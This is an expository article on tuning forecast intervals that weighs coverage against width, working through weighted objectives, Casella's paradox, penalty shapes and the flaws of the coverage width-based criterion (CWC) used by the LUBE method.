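# Weighting coverage against width when tuning forecast intervals

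## Coverage, width and why they conflict

A forecast interval, often called a prediction interval, gives a lower and an upper bound for a quantity not yet observed, with a stated probability that the quantity will fall between them. For example, a forecaster might say that tomorrow's peak electricity demand will be between 41 and 47 gigawatts, with 90% probability. Forecasters issue intervals when a decision requires more information than a single best guess provides. The survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of health authorities planning hospital capacity and grid operators balancing supply against demand.

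A forecast interval can fail in two ways. The outcome may fall outside it more often than the stated probability allows, or the interval may be too wide to plan around. Fixing one problem usually makes the other worse, so anyone who tunes a forecasting model, adjusting its settings until its intervals look good on past data, has to balance the two. Many methods combine measures of both problems into a single number and minimise it, using a weight that sets how much each problem counts. People often choose this weight without giving a reason.

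### Ten forecasts by hand

Suppose a weather service issues 90% intervals for the next day's maximum temperature, in °C, on ten days. The stated probability, 90%, is the nominal level, usually written 1−α. Here α = 0.1, the share of outcomes that should fall outside the intervals.

| Day | Lower bound | Upper bound | Outcome | Width | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 15 | 6 | yes |
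| 2 | 10 | 16 | 11 | 6 | yes |
| 3 | 14 | 22 | 23 | 8 | no |
| 4 | 9 | 14 | 12 | 5 | yes |
| 5 | 16 | 23 | 20 | 7 | yes |
| 6 | 13 | 18 | 14 | 5 | yes |
| 7 | 8 | 15 | 9 | 7 | yes |
| 8 | 11 | 17 | 16 | 6 | yes |
| 9 | 15 | 21 | 13 | 6 | no |
| 10 | 17 | 21 | 19 | 4 | yes |

Let l and u be the two bounds, y the outcome and n the number of forecasts. Empirical coverage is the share of outcomes that landed inside:

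coverage = (number of forecasts with l ≤ y ≤ u) / n = 8/10 = 80%

Papers often label this PICP, for "prediction interval coverage probability", as *Local Matters* (2026) does. The name is a little misleading, since PICP is an observed share. The true coverage is the actual probability, meaning the share over infinitely many forecasts.

Coverage error is the difference from the nominal level:

coverage error = coverage − (1−α) = 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10

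A negative value means undercoverage: the intervals contain the outcome too rarely. Intervals whose coverage agrees with the nominal level are reliable, or calibrated.

Average width measures sharpness, the narrowness of the intervals:

average width = (sum of all u − l) / n = 60/10 = 6.0 °C

To compare intervals for temperature with intervals for, say, wave height, researchers often divide by the range of the observed outcomes, as in *A Novel Framework for Significant Wave Height Prediction* (2025):

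normalised width = average width / (max y − min y) = 6.0 / (23 − 9) = 0.43

The divisor depends only on the highest and lowest outcomes. If day 3 had reached 37 °C, the range would have doubled to 28 and the normalised width would have halved to 0.21, even though the intervals and the days they missed would have been the same. Any criterion that contains normalised width is sensitive to extreme outcomes in the same way.

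### How fast the width grows

The service can fix its undercoverage by moving every bound outwards. Adding one degree on each side captures day 3's outcome and raises coverage to 90%, with an average width of 8.0 °C. Adding two degrees on each side also captures day 9's, which raises coverage to 100% and the average width to 10.0 °C. Widening an interval never excludes an outcome it already contains, so coverage can only rise or stay the same as width grows. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity has perfect coverage, and *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of numerical forecasts by language models, gives this as a reason to score width too. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) notes that a forecast that puts all its probability on one value is perfectly sharp but will nearly always be wrong.

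Between these extremes, the extra width needed for each additional point of coverage keeps changing. If a forecaster believes the outcome follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the interval from μ − zσ to μ + zσ is 2zσ wide and contains the outcome with probability 2Φ(z) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Choosing the coverage therefore determines z, which determines the width for a given σ.

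| Nominal level | z | Width | Extra width per added percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.282 | 2.56σ | |
| 90% | 1.645 | 3.29σ | 0.07σ |
| 95% | 1.960 | 3.92σ | 0.13σ |
| 99% | 2.576 | 5.15σ | 0.31σ |

Each percentage point of coverage between 95% and 99% adds, on average, more than four times as much width as each point between 80% and 90%, because fewer outcomes fall in the outer ranges that the interval expands to include. Full coverage would require infinite width.

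An interval of given coverage naturally goes around the middle of a normal distribution, but on a lopsided distribution there is a choice. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, distinguish the equal-tailed interval, which leaves probability α/2 on each side, from the shortest interval with the required coverage. If a waiting time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, the equal-tailed 90% interval runs from 0.05 to 3.00 hours. The shortest runs from 0 to 2.30 hours, which is 22% narrower, but it misses only when the wait is long. That makes it a poor fit for somebody who fears long waits. The shortest interval is also hard to score, and it need not be unique. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, any stretch of length 0.9 is a shortest 90% interval.

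### Better information loosens the conflict

All of this assumes σ is fixed. A forecaster who learns something useful gets a smaller σ, and can then increase coverage and narrow the interval at the same time.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, use a simulation to show that intervals with nearly the same coverage can differ in width. On each of 10,000 occasions they drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution, to represent the current state of the atmosphere, and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. One forecaster knew μ. Another, the "climatological" forecaster, knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has variance 2. Their 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes, with average widths of 3.29 and 4.65.

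If the informed forecaster issued μ ± 2 instead, the intervals would be 4.00 wide and cover about 95%, making them both narrower and higher in coverage than the climatological forecaster's. Coverage and width therefore conflict for a given model with given information. The model's coverage-width frontier is the curve showing the smallest average width it can reach at each level of coverage. Tuning moves a forecaster along that curve, while a better model shifts the whole curve. *CoCopula* (2026) plots curves of this kind for three power systems in the United States, with coverage targets from 50% to 95%. Its method gives the narrowest intervals at a given coverage among methods that combine several forecasts in the same way.

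### Coverage on average and coverage case by case

Overall coverage of 90% does not show which outcomes fall outside the intervals. *Learning Prediction Intervals for Regression* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines overall coverage as the probability that the outcome falls inside the interval when both the case and its outcome vary at random. Conditional coverage is stricter and requires the nominal level within each kind of case. The paper uses overall coverage because it is easier to measure and achieve.

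The gap between the two can be large. Suppose half of all days are settled, with a forecast error of standard deviation 1 °C, and half are unsettled, with 3 °C. Here are three ways to reach 90% overall, all centred on the right mean:

| Intervals | Coverage, settled days | Coverage, unsettled days | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same width every day | almost 100% | 80% | 7.69 °C |
| 90% on each kind of day | 90% | 90% | 6.58 °C |
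| Smallest average width at 90% overall | 96% | 84% | 6.27 °C |

The last row shows that an extra point of coverage takes three times as much width on an unsettled day as on a settled day at the same coverage level. A procedure that checks only overall coverage and rewards narrow intervals will therefore shift coverage away from unsettled days, which may well be when users most want the interval to contain the outcome.

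Researchers sometimes check for this by looking for a correlation between an interval's width and whether it contains the outcome, since under conditional coverage there should be none. The third row would fail this test, but the first would pass because its widths never vary, even though its coverage is the most uneven of the three. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) contains the same warning about methods with constant width. A more direct check is to compute coverage separately on subsets of the data, as *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) recommends, or over a moving window of time. In an example from the documentation of the forecasting package *conformalForecast* (2026), 90% intervals for data from New South Wales have close to 90% coverage over the full period, but coverage over a moving window of 100 intervals fluctuates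 appreciably.

### How precisely a sample measures coverage

Part of that fluctuation is luck. If the true coverage is c and the n forecasts hit or miss independently of each other, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of empirical coverage is

√(c(1−c)/n)

For 90% intervals, the standard error of measured coverage is about 9.5 percentage points with ten forecasts, 3 with 100 and 2 with 200. The weather service's 80% is therefore weak evidence against it, since a service with calibrated 90% intervals would catch eight or fewer outcomes out of ten about 26% of the time. Even with 200 forecasts, such a service's measured coverage would ordinarily fall anywhere between 86% and 94%. By the formula in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), estimating a true coverage of 90% to within one point at 95% confidence takes about 3,460 forecasts.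 Misses often cluster in time series, and when they do, the real error is larger than the formula gives.

Chen and colleagues point out that, because of sampling noise, true coverage can easily be below the nominal level even when empirical coverage is above it. When tuning, a search through many settings for the narrowest intervals that reach 90% empirical coverage tends to pick settings that were lucky on that sample. A one-point difference in coverage between two settings, measured on 200 forecasts, is mostly noise, but a criterion that adds a coverage term to width will still accept wider intervals to gain that point.

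### Sharpness subject to calibration

The best-known answer to the conflict comes from Gneiting and colleagues, who recommend maximising the sharpness of the forecasts subject to calibration. They treat calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. For intervals, this means discarding every candidate with the wrong coverage and choosing the narrowest of the rest. Besher and colleagues still treat calibration and sharpness as the governing principles in 2026, though in their experiments the two could favour quite different models.

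The rule puts calibration first and doesn't weight it against width. Width matters only once the intervals are calibrated, so narrower intervals can't make up for bad calibration. This makes sense if a user's first need is to trust that a 90% interval has 90% coverage, but it leaves two questions open.

Definitions of calibration differ in whether they allow intervals to cover more than the nominal level. Conformal prediction methods set the width of an interval from the size of past errors, and work on them usually treats an interval as valid if its coverage is at least the nominal level. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) calls this conservative validity, as opposed to exact validity, which requires coverage to equal the nominal level. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) describes a two-sided binomial test that rejects intervals for covering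 too much as well as too little. Definitions also differ in whether they require overall or conditional coverage. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that, with a strong enough notion of calibration, the sharpest calibrated forecast is also the ideal one. They also showed that a weaker, averaged notion is not enough, by constructing forecasts that pass an average test but are sharper than the true distributions. Similarly, the intervals in the third row of the table above are narrower than the correct intervals for each kind of day and are calibrated only overall.

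The other open question is what to do when no candidate is both calibrated and useful. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*. They used meta-analyses, which pool the published studies of an effect, to forecast what individual laboratories would find when they repeated the experiment. One test case was ManyBabies 4, in which laboratories around the world checked whether infants prefer characters who help others to characters who hinder them. For each of 33 results, four models produced 95% intervals with two methods, a nonparametric one that builds on the spread of effects in the published studies and a standard parametric one that assumes a bell-shaped distribution.

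| Model | Nonparametric: coverage, width | Parametric: coverage, width |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 84.8%, 2.68 | 84.8%, 2.79 |
| Pooled average, corrected for publication bias | 84.8%, 2.67 | 87.9%, 2.83 |
| Uses study characteristics | 84.8%, 2.62 | 100%, 6.30 |
| Uses study characteristics, corrected for publication bias | 87.9%, 2.62 | 100%, 9.63 |

Widths are in standard deviations of infants' responses. The pooled effect in the published studies was 0.33, so the widest intervals are about 29 times that effect, and Li and colleagues call the two sets with full coverage "largely uninformative". Chance probably doesn't explain the other sets' shortfall in coverage. If the 33 results were independent, true 95% intervals would contain 28 or fewer of them only about 2% of the time. The models lacked information because all the laboratories followed one protocol, so the characteristics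 that the models could use barely differed between them, and the results varied for reasons that nobody had measured.

In ManyBabies 1, a sister project on infants' preference for the way adults talk to babies, better modelling improved both coverage and width. Correcting one model for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, raised the coverage of its nonparametric intervals from 88.5% to 95.2% and reduced their width from 2.65 to 2.15.

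The rule works poorly for ManyBabies 4. If "calibrated" means at least 95% coverage, the rule selects the intervals that are 6.30 wide, which hardly anyone could use. If it means close to 95% in either direction, there may be no intervals to select. A researcher planning a replication might reasonably prefer 87.9% coverage at a width of 2.62 to 100% at 6.30, but that means giving up 12 points of coverage for narrower intervals, and the rule doesn't include a way to weigh one against the other.

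## What a fixed weight on coverage does to the interval

To choose between 87.9% coverage at a width of 2.62 and 100% at 6.30, a researcher needs a price for coverage. The simplest way to set one is to pick a number λ, the weight, and look for the interval that minimises

J = expected width − λ × coverage

A larger λ gives a wider interval. Statisticians have used this objective mostly for confidence intervals, which bracket a fixed unknown quantity such as a population mean instead of a future outcome, but the algebra is the same for forecast intervals. *Decision Approach and Empirical Bayes FCR-Controlling Interval for Mixed Prior Model* (Zhao, 2009) traces the objective to a 1976 paper by Faith. Some authors put the weight on width and minimise b × width − coverage, which is the same problem with λ = 1/b. Every weight below is on coverage.

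The nominal level doesn't appear in J. Writing the second term as λ × (coverage − 0.95) adds the same constant, 0.95λ, to J for every interval, so the same interval is still best. Minimising J therefore gives whatever coverage λ implies, even if the interval is labelled 95%.

### Why both endpoints have the same density

The forecast density f gives the probability per unit of outcome. If f is 0.05 per °C at 20 °C, a 0.1 °C range around 20 °C has a probability of about 0.5%.

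Suppose the forecaster raises the upper bound u by a tiny amount ε. The width grows by ε and the coverage by f(u) × ε, so J changes by

ε − λ f(u) ε = ε (1 − λ f(u))

The change is negative, and so worth making, as long as f(u) is greater than 1/λ. Once f(u) has fallen below 1/λ, moving the bound further out costs more in width than it brings in coverage. The same goes for the lower bound l, so at the minimum

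f(l) = f(u) = 1/λ

Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) derive this condition in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* by differentiating J with respect to each endpoint. If the density has a single peak, the best interval consists of all the values whose density exceeds 1/λ. Rice, Lumley and Szpiro (2008) point out in *Trading Bias for Precision* that if the density has two peaks, those values can form two separate ranges.

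Equal density at the two ends also makes the interval the shortest for its coverage. If the density were higher at the upper end, the forecaster could raise the upper bound a little and the lower bound by more, keeping the same coverage with a narrower interval. Minimising J therefore always gives a point on the coverage-width frontier, and λ determines which one.

A fixed weight λ on coverage sets how much width the forecaster will add to gain coverage. At the minimum of the objective, the last bit of coverage added exactly λ units of width per unit of coverage, or λ/100 per percentage point. For temperature forecasts in °C, λ = 17.1 means that the forecaster will widen the interval by up to 0.17 °C to gain one more point. Hardly anyone has such a figure in mind. Owen (2025) remarks in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* that statistics has many rules of thumb, but none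 for how much wider an interval may reasonably be in return for one point less undercoverage.

### One weight, eight degrees of uncertainty

For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, the density at a distance of zσ from the mean is φ(z)/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. Setting this equal to 1/λ gives

φ(z) = σ/λ, so z = √(2 ln(λ / (σ√(2π))))

The best interval runs from μ − zσ to μ + zσ. The lecture notes *Interval Estimation II* work through a case with σ = 1 and a weight of 0.2 on width, equivalent to λ = 5. This gives z = 1.18 and 76% coverage.

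A forecaster who wants 95% coverage needs z = 1.96. Since φ(1.96) = 0.0584, the required weight is σ/0.0584 = 17.1σ. Casella and Hwang (2012), in *Shrinkage Confidence Procedures*, call the choice of weight "somewhat critical" and make it in the same way, by requiring the objective to reproduce the usual interval. This gives a weight of 17.1 for a single quantity with σ = 1 and 95% coverage.

The weight is then right for σ = 1. The table shows what happens when λ stays at 17.1 and σ changes.

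| σ | z | Width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 2.3 | 98% |
| 1 | 1.96 | 3.9 | 95% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 6.3 | 88% |
| 3 | 1.28 | 7.7 | 80% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 8.3 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 7.9 | 57% |
| 6 | 0.51 | 6.1 | 39% |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Coverage falls all the way down the column, but the width grows with σ at first, peaks when z = 1 (at σ of about 4.1, with 68% coverage), and then shrinks. Past that point, a forecaster who becomes less certain issues a narrower interval. Once σ exceeds λ/√(2π), about 6.8, even the peak of the density is below 1/λ. The weighted coverage gained from any interval is then smaller than the penalty for its width, so the best interval has zero width.

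### Units, sample size and volatile days

The weight λ has the same unit as the outcome, because λ × coverage has to be comparable with a width. If the weather service switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a σ of 1 becomes 1.8, and the same λ of 17.1 gives 90% coverage instead of 95%. A grid operator with σ = 1 gigawatt gets 95% intervals from λ = 17.1, but in megawatts σ is 1,000 and the same weight gives zero width. Converting the weight to 17,100 megawatts fixes this, but a weight copied from a paper on another variable can't be converted this way.

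Dividing the width by the range of the outcomes removes its unit, but the effective weight on coverage then depends on that range. With a range of 14 °C, a weight of 1.22 is equivalent to a weight of 17.1 °C for unnormalised width, and gives 95% coverage for σ = 1. If one hot day doubles the range, the equivalent weight also doubles and coverage rises to 98%.

With a fixed weight, the coverage of a confidence interval also depends on the amount of data, which Rice and colleagues list among the reasons the weight is hard to interpret. Suppose single readings have a standard deviation of 4 and λ is 17.1. One reading gives an interval for the mean with 70% coverage. The average of 16 readings has a standard deviation of 1, so its interval has 95% coverage, and 100 readings give 98%. Owen therefore suggests rescaling the length by σ and the sample size, or penalising squared length, so that the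 same λ can be used for different amounts of data.

The most serious consequence of a fixed weight is that it gives volatile cases lower coverage than calm ones. With σ = 1 °C on settled days and σ = 3 °C on unsettled days, as before, a λ of 17.1 gives 95% coverage on settled days and 80% on unsettled days, or 87.5% overall if the two are equally common. Raising λ to about 20.3 brings overall coverage to 90% with the smallest possible average width for that coverage, but coverage is still only 84% on unsettled days, compared with 96% on settled days.

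Müller and Norets (2016), in *Credibility of Confidence Sets in Nonstandard Econometric Problems*, discuss a similar case, which goes back to the statistician David Cox in 1958. An observation has a standard deviation of 1 or 5, each with probability one half, and the analyst knows which. Intervals of ±1.96 standard deviations cover 95% in both cases. Intervals of ±2.58 in the precise case and ±1.70 in the imprecise case also cover 95% overall, and their average width is smaller, 11.1 instead of 11.8. In the imprecise case, though, they cover only about 91%. (Minimising J with λ of about 54 gives nearly the same intervals.)

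To show what is wrong with the narrower intervals, Müller and Norets imagine an inspector who sees the data and may bet against any interval at odds that match the stated 95%. The inspector wins 1 if the interval misses the true value and loses 1/19 otherwise. The inspector breaks even on average against ±1.96. By betting against the narrower intervals only when the standard deviation is 5, the inspector gains an average of about 0.04 per bet, wherever the true value lies.

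### Casella's paradox

Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, showed that objectives of the form of J can lead to paradoxical intervals, such as those that collapse to zero width. They studied the problem for Student's t, where an analyst estimates the mean of normal data without knowing σ, and so estimates σ by the sample standard deviation s. The usual 95% interval is wide when s is large. A rule that reports a single point whenever s is above some high threshold, and the usual interval otherwise, has a lower expected J than always reporting the usual interval, whatever the true mean and σ are. Owen reports that James Berger gave Casella and colleagues this example.

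Coverage cannot exceed 1, so the coverage term can lower J by at most λ, and any interval wider than λ has a positive J. A single point has zero width and practically no chance of being exactly right, so its J is 0. Replacing any interval wider than λ with a point therefore always improves J.

Comparing forecasts by J can favor the wrong one well before the best interval shrinks to nothing. Askanazi and colleagues compare a forecaster who always reports the single value 0, which has J = 0, with one who reports the correct 95% interval for a normal outcome with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The correct interval is 3.92σ wide, so its J is 3.92σ − 0.95λ, which is positive, and therefore worse, whenever σ is more than about a quarter of λ. With λ = 17.1 and σ = 5, the correct 95% interval scores worse than a forecast that is never right. An empty interval can be a sensible answer when width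 has practical drawbacks, but it doesn't meet a request for a 95% interval.

Müller and Norets show that the problem can arise without a normal distribution or even a large σ. In their example, an unknown quantity has one of two values, and the data can take three forms. The first form points strongly to one value, the second points strongly to the other, and the third is equally likely under both. With a weight between 1.03 and 2, the best report after the third form is the empty set, because including either value adds one unit of length for only a 50% chance of being right. The same empty set also appears without any weight, when the analyst looks for the 95% sets with the smallest average length. So part of the problem comes from averaging length over easy and hard cases, and a coverage requirement alone doesn't fix that.

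Outcomes with a lump of probability at one value cause the opposite problem. Zhao worked on data from thousands of genes, most of which probably had an effect of exactly zero. Adding the single value zero to any set of plausible effects raises its coverage and leaves its length unchanged. Minimising J therefore puts zero into every set, which makes the sets useless for finding the genes that have an effect. Daily rainfall has a similar lump, because many days are dry. Zhao added a second weight that penalises including zero, and this weight needs its own justification.

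### Repairs to the width term

Since the paradox comes from a width that can grow without limit set against a coverage that can't, most repairs change the width term. The most direct one divides by the standard deviation:

J = width/σ − k × coverage

For a normal forecast, the condition becomes φ(z) = 1/k, which no longer contains σ, so coverage is the same on calm and volatile days and doesn't depend on the unit of measurement. Kabaila (2012), in *Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation*, proved that in the Student's t setting, with the standard prior that favours no particular mean or σ, a suitable k gives exactly the usual interval.

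Dividing by σ requires its true value, which is known in a simulation but not for tomorrow's temperature. Using the forecaster's own σ instead would let a forecaster reduce the penalty on width by overstating the uncertainty. The right k also depends on the shape of the distribution. For a standard deviation of 1, 95% coverage requires a k of 17.1 if the outcome is normal, 20 if it is exponential, and 28.3 if it follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. If all values in a range are equally likely, no k gives 95% coverage, because the best interval is the whole range when k is above 3.46 and empty when k is below it. Kabaila advises against using the loss more widely, calling it an attempt to "shoehorn" two very different criteria into one, and prefers to minimise average length under a coverage requirement.

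Casella and colleagues took another route and replaced the width by a function S(width) that rises from 0 and levels off:

J = S(width) − coverage, for example with S(width) = width / (width + κ)

The constant κ is the width at which S reaches one half. In *Asymptotically heavier tailed distributions*, the statistics blogger madhadron summarises the conditions on S. Its limit must be exactly 1, because a higher limit brings back the paradox and a lower one can make the best interval the entire number line. Another condition concerns how S approaches its limit compared with the tails of the distribution.

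With the example function and a normal forecast, coverage no longer collapses in the volatile cases. If κ = 7.1, coverage is 95% at σ = 1, 94% at σ = 2, 96% at σ = 4 and 98% at σ = 10, whereas a plain width term takes it from 95% to zero over the same range. But coverage is this steady only at levels around 95%. The best interval for a normal forecast under this function never covers less than 94.2%, whatever κ and σ are, so the function cannot produce a 90% interval. κ also has no obvious meaning and, like λ, has to change with the unit. Askanazi and colleagues conclude that forms of S which would let a researcher state a desired trade-off consistently "remain elusive".

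They look at the logarithm of width as another possibility:

J = ln(width) − δ × coverage

Changing the unit only adds a constant to the logarithm, so it doesn't affect the comparison. With δ = 1, one percentage point of coverage counts as much as 1% of the width, which is far too little for a 95% interval. Going from 95% to 94% coverage narrows a normal interval by about 4%, so at δ = 1 this cut improves the score, and so does every further cut. A normal forecast needs δ of about 4.4 for 95% coverage to be even a local optimum.

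Using the logarithm of the width can give only a local optimum, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and a zero-width interval therefore beats every other interval at any δ. Askanazi and colleagues note this danger in a footnote and suggest the logarithm for judging forecasts after the event. Tuning with it would require a lower limit on the width, since the search would otherwise find the zero-width solution. Coverage also depends on the order of averaging. Averaging the logarithms of the individual widths gives calm and volatile days the same coverage. Taking the logarithm of the average width instead applies a single rate of exchange between coverage and width to all days, equal to δ times that average, so volatile days again get too little coverage.

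Rice and colleagues dropped the hit-or-miss term altogether. For an interval with midpoint d and half-width r, their loss is

γ r + (y − d)²/r

Dividing the squared distance by r puts both terms in the unit of y, so γ is a pure number. If the forecast has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected loss is γr + (σ² + (μ − d)²)/r. The best midpoint is d = μ, and setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives γ = σ²/r², so the best interval is

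μ ± σ/√γ

The interval now widens in proportion to the standard deviation σ, and no value of σ makes it collapse. A γ of 0.26 gives the familiar μ ± 1.96σ.

Coverage no longer appears in the loss, however, and depends on γ and the shape of the forecast. The same γ = 0.26 gives 95% coverage for a normal outcome, 93.7% for a Laplace one and 100% for a uniform one. For the exponential waiting time with a mean of one hour, it gives an interval from −0.96 to 2.96 hours, which includes impossible negative times. The interval also depends on the scale, so computing it for the logarithm of the waiting time and converting back gives a different answer. A forecaster who wants a stated coverage level for a lopsided outcome would have to pick a new γ for each shape, which takes the same knowledge of the distribution as picking λ.

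Askanazi and colleagues think this difficulty is general. They want a loss that is minimised by the shortest interval with the right coverage, and that an evaluator can compute without knowing the true distribution. They find it very hard to meet both requirements except in special cases, such as normal outcomes. They advise forecasters to issue whole probability distributions instead of intervals, since evaluators can compare distributions using existing scoring rules. This is good advice for a forecaster who has a whole distribution, but less helpful to a user who has received only a lower and an upper bound.

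### The shape of the coverage penalty

Another way out leaves the width alone and changes the coverage term, so that it refers to the nominal level. With a target of 95%, the common forms are

- absolute: width + λ × |coverage − 0.95|
- one-sided: width + λ × max(0, 0.95 − coverage)
- squared: width + λ × (coverage − 0.95)²

Some methods multiply the two terms instead of adding them, which causes other problems. For a normal forecast with σ = 1, the additive forms give the following coverage. The plain reward column uses the objective J from above.

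| λ | Plain reward | Absolute or one-sided | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.4% | 72% |
| 17.1 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 79% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 95.0% | 94.2% |

The absolute and one-sided penalties have a kink at 95%. Below that target, each extra unit of coverage reduces the penalty by λ and adds σ/φ(z) to the width, an amount that rises with coverage and reaches 17.1σ at 95%. If λ is greater than 17.1σ, widening the interval lowers the total loss all the way up to 95%. Beyond 95%, more coverage no longer reduces the penalty, so any λ above 17.1σ, however large, gives exactly 95%. The threshold is about 9.7σ for 90% intervals and 69σ for 99% intervals.

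This makes λ much easier to choose, but the threshold still grows with σ. A weight of 100 is enough up to σ = 5.8, but at σ = 10 coverage drops to 90%. And if the penalty applies to overall coverage, as it usually must, volatile cases are still covered less often than the target. For the settled and unsettled days with a 90% target, any λ above 20.3 gives 90% coverage overall, but again with 96% on settled days and 84% on unsettled ones.

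A very large weight can make the choice between candidate intervals more sensitive to sampling error, even if it has no effect on the ideal interval. With 200 forecasts, the standard error of a measured coverage near 95% is about 1.5 percentage points. At λ = 100, a chance shortfall of this size adds 1.5 to the objective, compared with a width of 3.9 for σ = 1.

A squared penalty is smooth, and its slope is almost zero near the target. Giving up a little coverage there adds almost nothing to the penalty but narrows the interval as much as ever, so the minimum always lies below 95%. For σ = 1, the shortfall is about five points at λ = 100 and just under one point at λ = 1,000. It also grows with σ, and at λ = 1,000 and σ = 4 coverage is 92.5%. A smooth penalty is convenient for optimisation software, but its users should expect undercoverage even when the model is perfect.

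The absolute and one-sided penalties lead to the same interval when a forecaster can adjust the width freely, but they can differ when the choice is between a few finished candidates. Suppose one model covers 97% with a width of 4.0, and another covers 95% with a width of 4.1. With λ = 17.1, the absolute penalty adds 0.34 to the first model's score and so selects the second, which is wider and covers less. The one-sided penalty selects the first. Owen doubts that coverage above the nominal level makes an interval better, but notes that intervals which cover too much are already penalized for their extra length. This seems a good reason to prefer the one-sided form for tuning, unless the user needs the stated level to be exact.

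Askanazi and colleagues derive the one-sided penalty from a game in which a forecaster chooses an interval and an adversary chooses how heavily to weight undercoverage. If the weight has no upper limit, any shortfall in coverage makes the penalty infinite, so the forecaster's best choice is the shortest interval with the right coverage. This is again sharpness subject to calibration, which cannot rank two forecasts that both undercover. If the weight has an upper limit, that limit acts as λ and the two forecasts can be compared.

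The ManyBabies 4 forecasts by Li and colleagues show how much the shape of the coverage term can matter. The wide intervals are 3.68 wider than the narrow ones. Under the plain reward, they gain 12.1 points of coverage and score better if λ is above 30. Under the one-sided penalty, only the 7.1 points up to the 95% target count, so the wide intervals need a λ above 52. The absolute penalty also penalizes the 5 points beyond the target, which raises the threshold to about 174. Under the squared penalty, the threshold is about 1,430. A researcher who sets λ = 40 would pick the wide intervals under the plain reward and the narrow ones under each of the other three.

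## The coverage width-based criterion and how it can be gamed

The objectives in the previous section add a coverage term to a width term. A criterion that multiplies them instead spread through electricity and wind power forecasting in the 2010s. Khosravi, Nahavandi and Creighton (2010), in *Construction of optimal prediction intervals for load forecasting problems*, proposed it for forecasts of electricity demand. Their coverage width-based criterion, or CWC, is

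CWC = W × (1 + exp(η × s)) if coverage is below the nominal level

CWC = W otherwise

W is the normalised average width and s is the shortfall, meaning the nominal level minus the empirical coverage. The user chooses η (eta), a positive number. A lower CWC is better.

A year later, Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues (2011), in *Lower upper bound estimation method for construction of neural network-based prediction intervals*, built a forecasting method called LUBE around the criterion. Its neural network has two outputs, the lower and the upper bound. Training a network normally requires the right answer for each past case, but past data contain only outcomes, not the right bounds. LUBE can train without them because CWC is calculated from only the network's bounds and the outcomes. It looks for network settings with a low CWC by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and occasionally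 accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, list later uses of LUBE for wind speed, solar energy, gas flow and landslides.

### What η does

The parameter η sets how fast the penalty grows with the shortfall. Khosravi and colleagues suggest 50. With a normalised width of 0.3 and a shortfall of 2 points, the exponent is 50 × 0.02 = 1, so

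CWC = 0.3 × (1 + 2.718) = 1.12

| Shortfall | CWC at η = 10 | CWC at η = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| barely above zero | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 points | 0.67 | 1.12 |
| 5 points | 0.79 | 3.95 |
| 10 points | 1.12 | 44.8 |

The weather service's ten forecasts, with 80% coverage and a normalised width of 0.43, have a CWC of 64. Moving every bound out by one degree raises coverage to 90% and lowers the CWC to 0.57.

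The exact value of η hardly matters to a forecaster who can adjust the width freely. At η = 50, each point of coverage just below the target is worth about 25% of the width, and further down it is worth nearly 50%. A normal 90% interval gets only about 3% narrower for each point of coverage it loses, so stopping short of the target doesn't improve the score, even at η = 10.

The choice of η matters more when comparing finished models that all fall short of the target coverage. Suppose one model covers 88% with a width of 0.30 and another covers 86% with a width of 0.25. At η = 50 they score 1.12 and 2.10, so the wider model has the better (lower) score. At η = 10 they score 0.67 and 0.62, so the narrower one does. The formula gives no basis for choosing η.

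### A single miss can double the score

As the shortfall shrinks towards zero, exp(η × s) approaches 1, not 0. The smallest shortfall therefore doubles CWC, whatever η is.

With 200 forecasts, a 90% target and η = 50, a model whose intervals contain 180 outcomes scores W, while one with equally wide intervals that contain 179 scores 2.28 W. The first model's intervals could therefore be more than twice as wide as the second's and still score better. That one-outcome difference is usually luck. A model with perfectly calibrated 90% intervals would capture fewer than 180 outcomes about 44% of the time, and each time its score would more than double.

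*Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019), on wind power, gives an example of this misranking in two sets of intervals with similar coverage, one much narrower than the other. The narrow set has a CWC of 1.212 and the wide set 0.300, so the criterion selects the wide one.

### Zero width is a perfect score

Because the penalty multiplies the width, intervals of zero width have a CWC of zero, the lowest possible value, even though they contain practically no outcomes. Zero width therefore minimises CWC for every forecasting problem, whereas it can minimise the additive objective J only when the forecast is uncertain enough.

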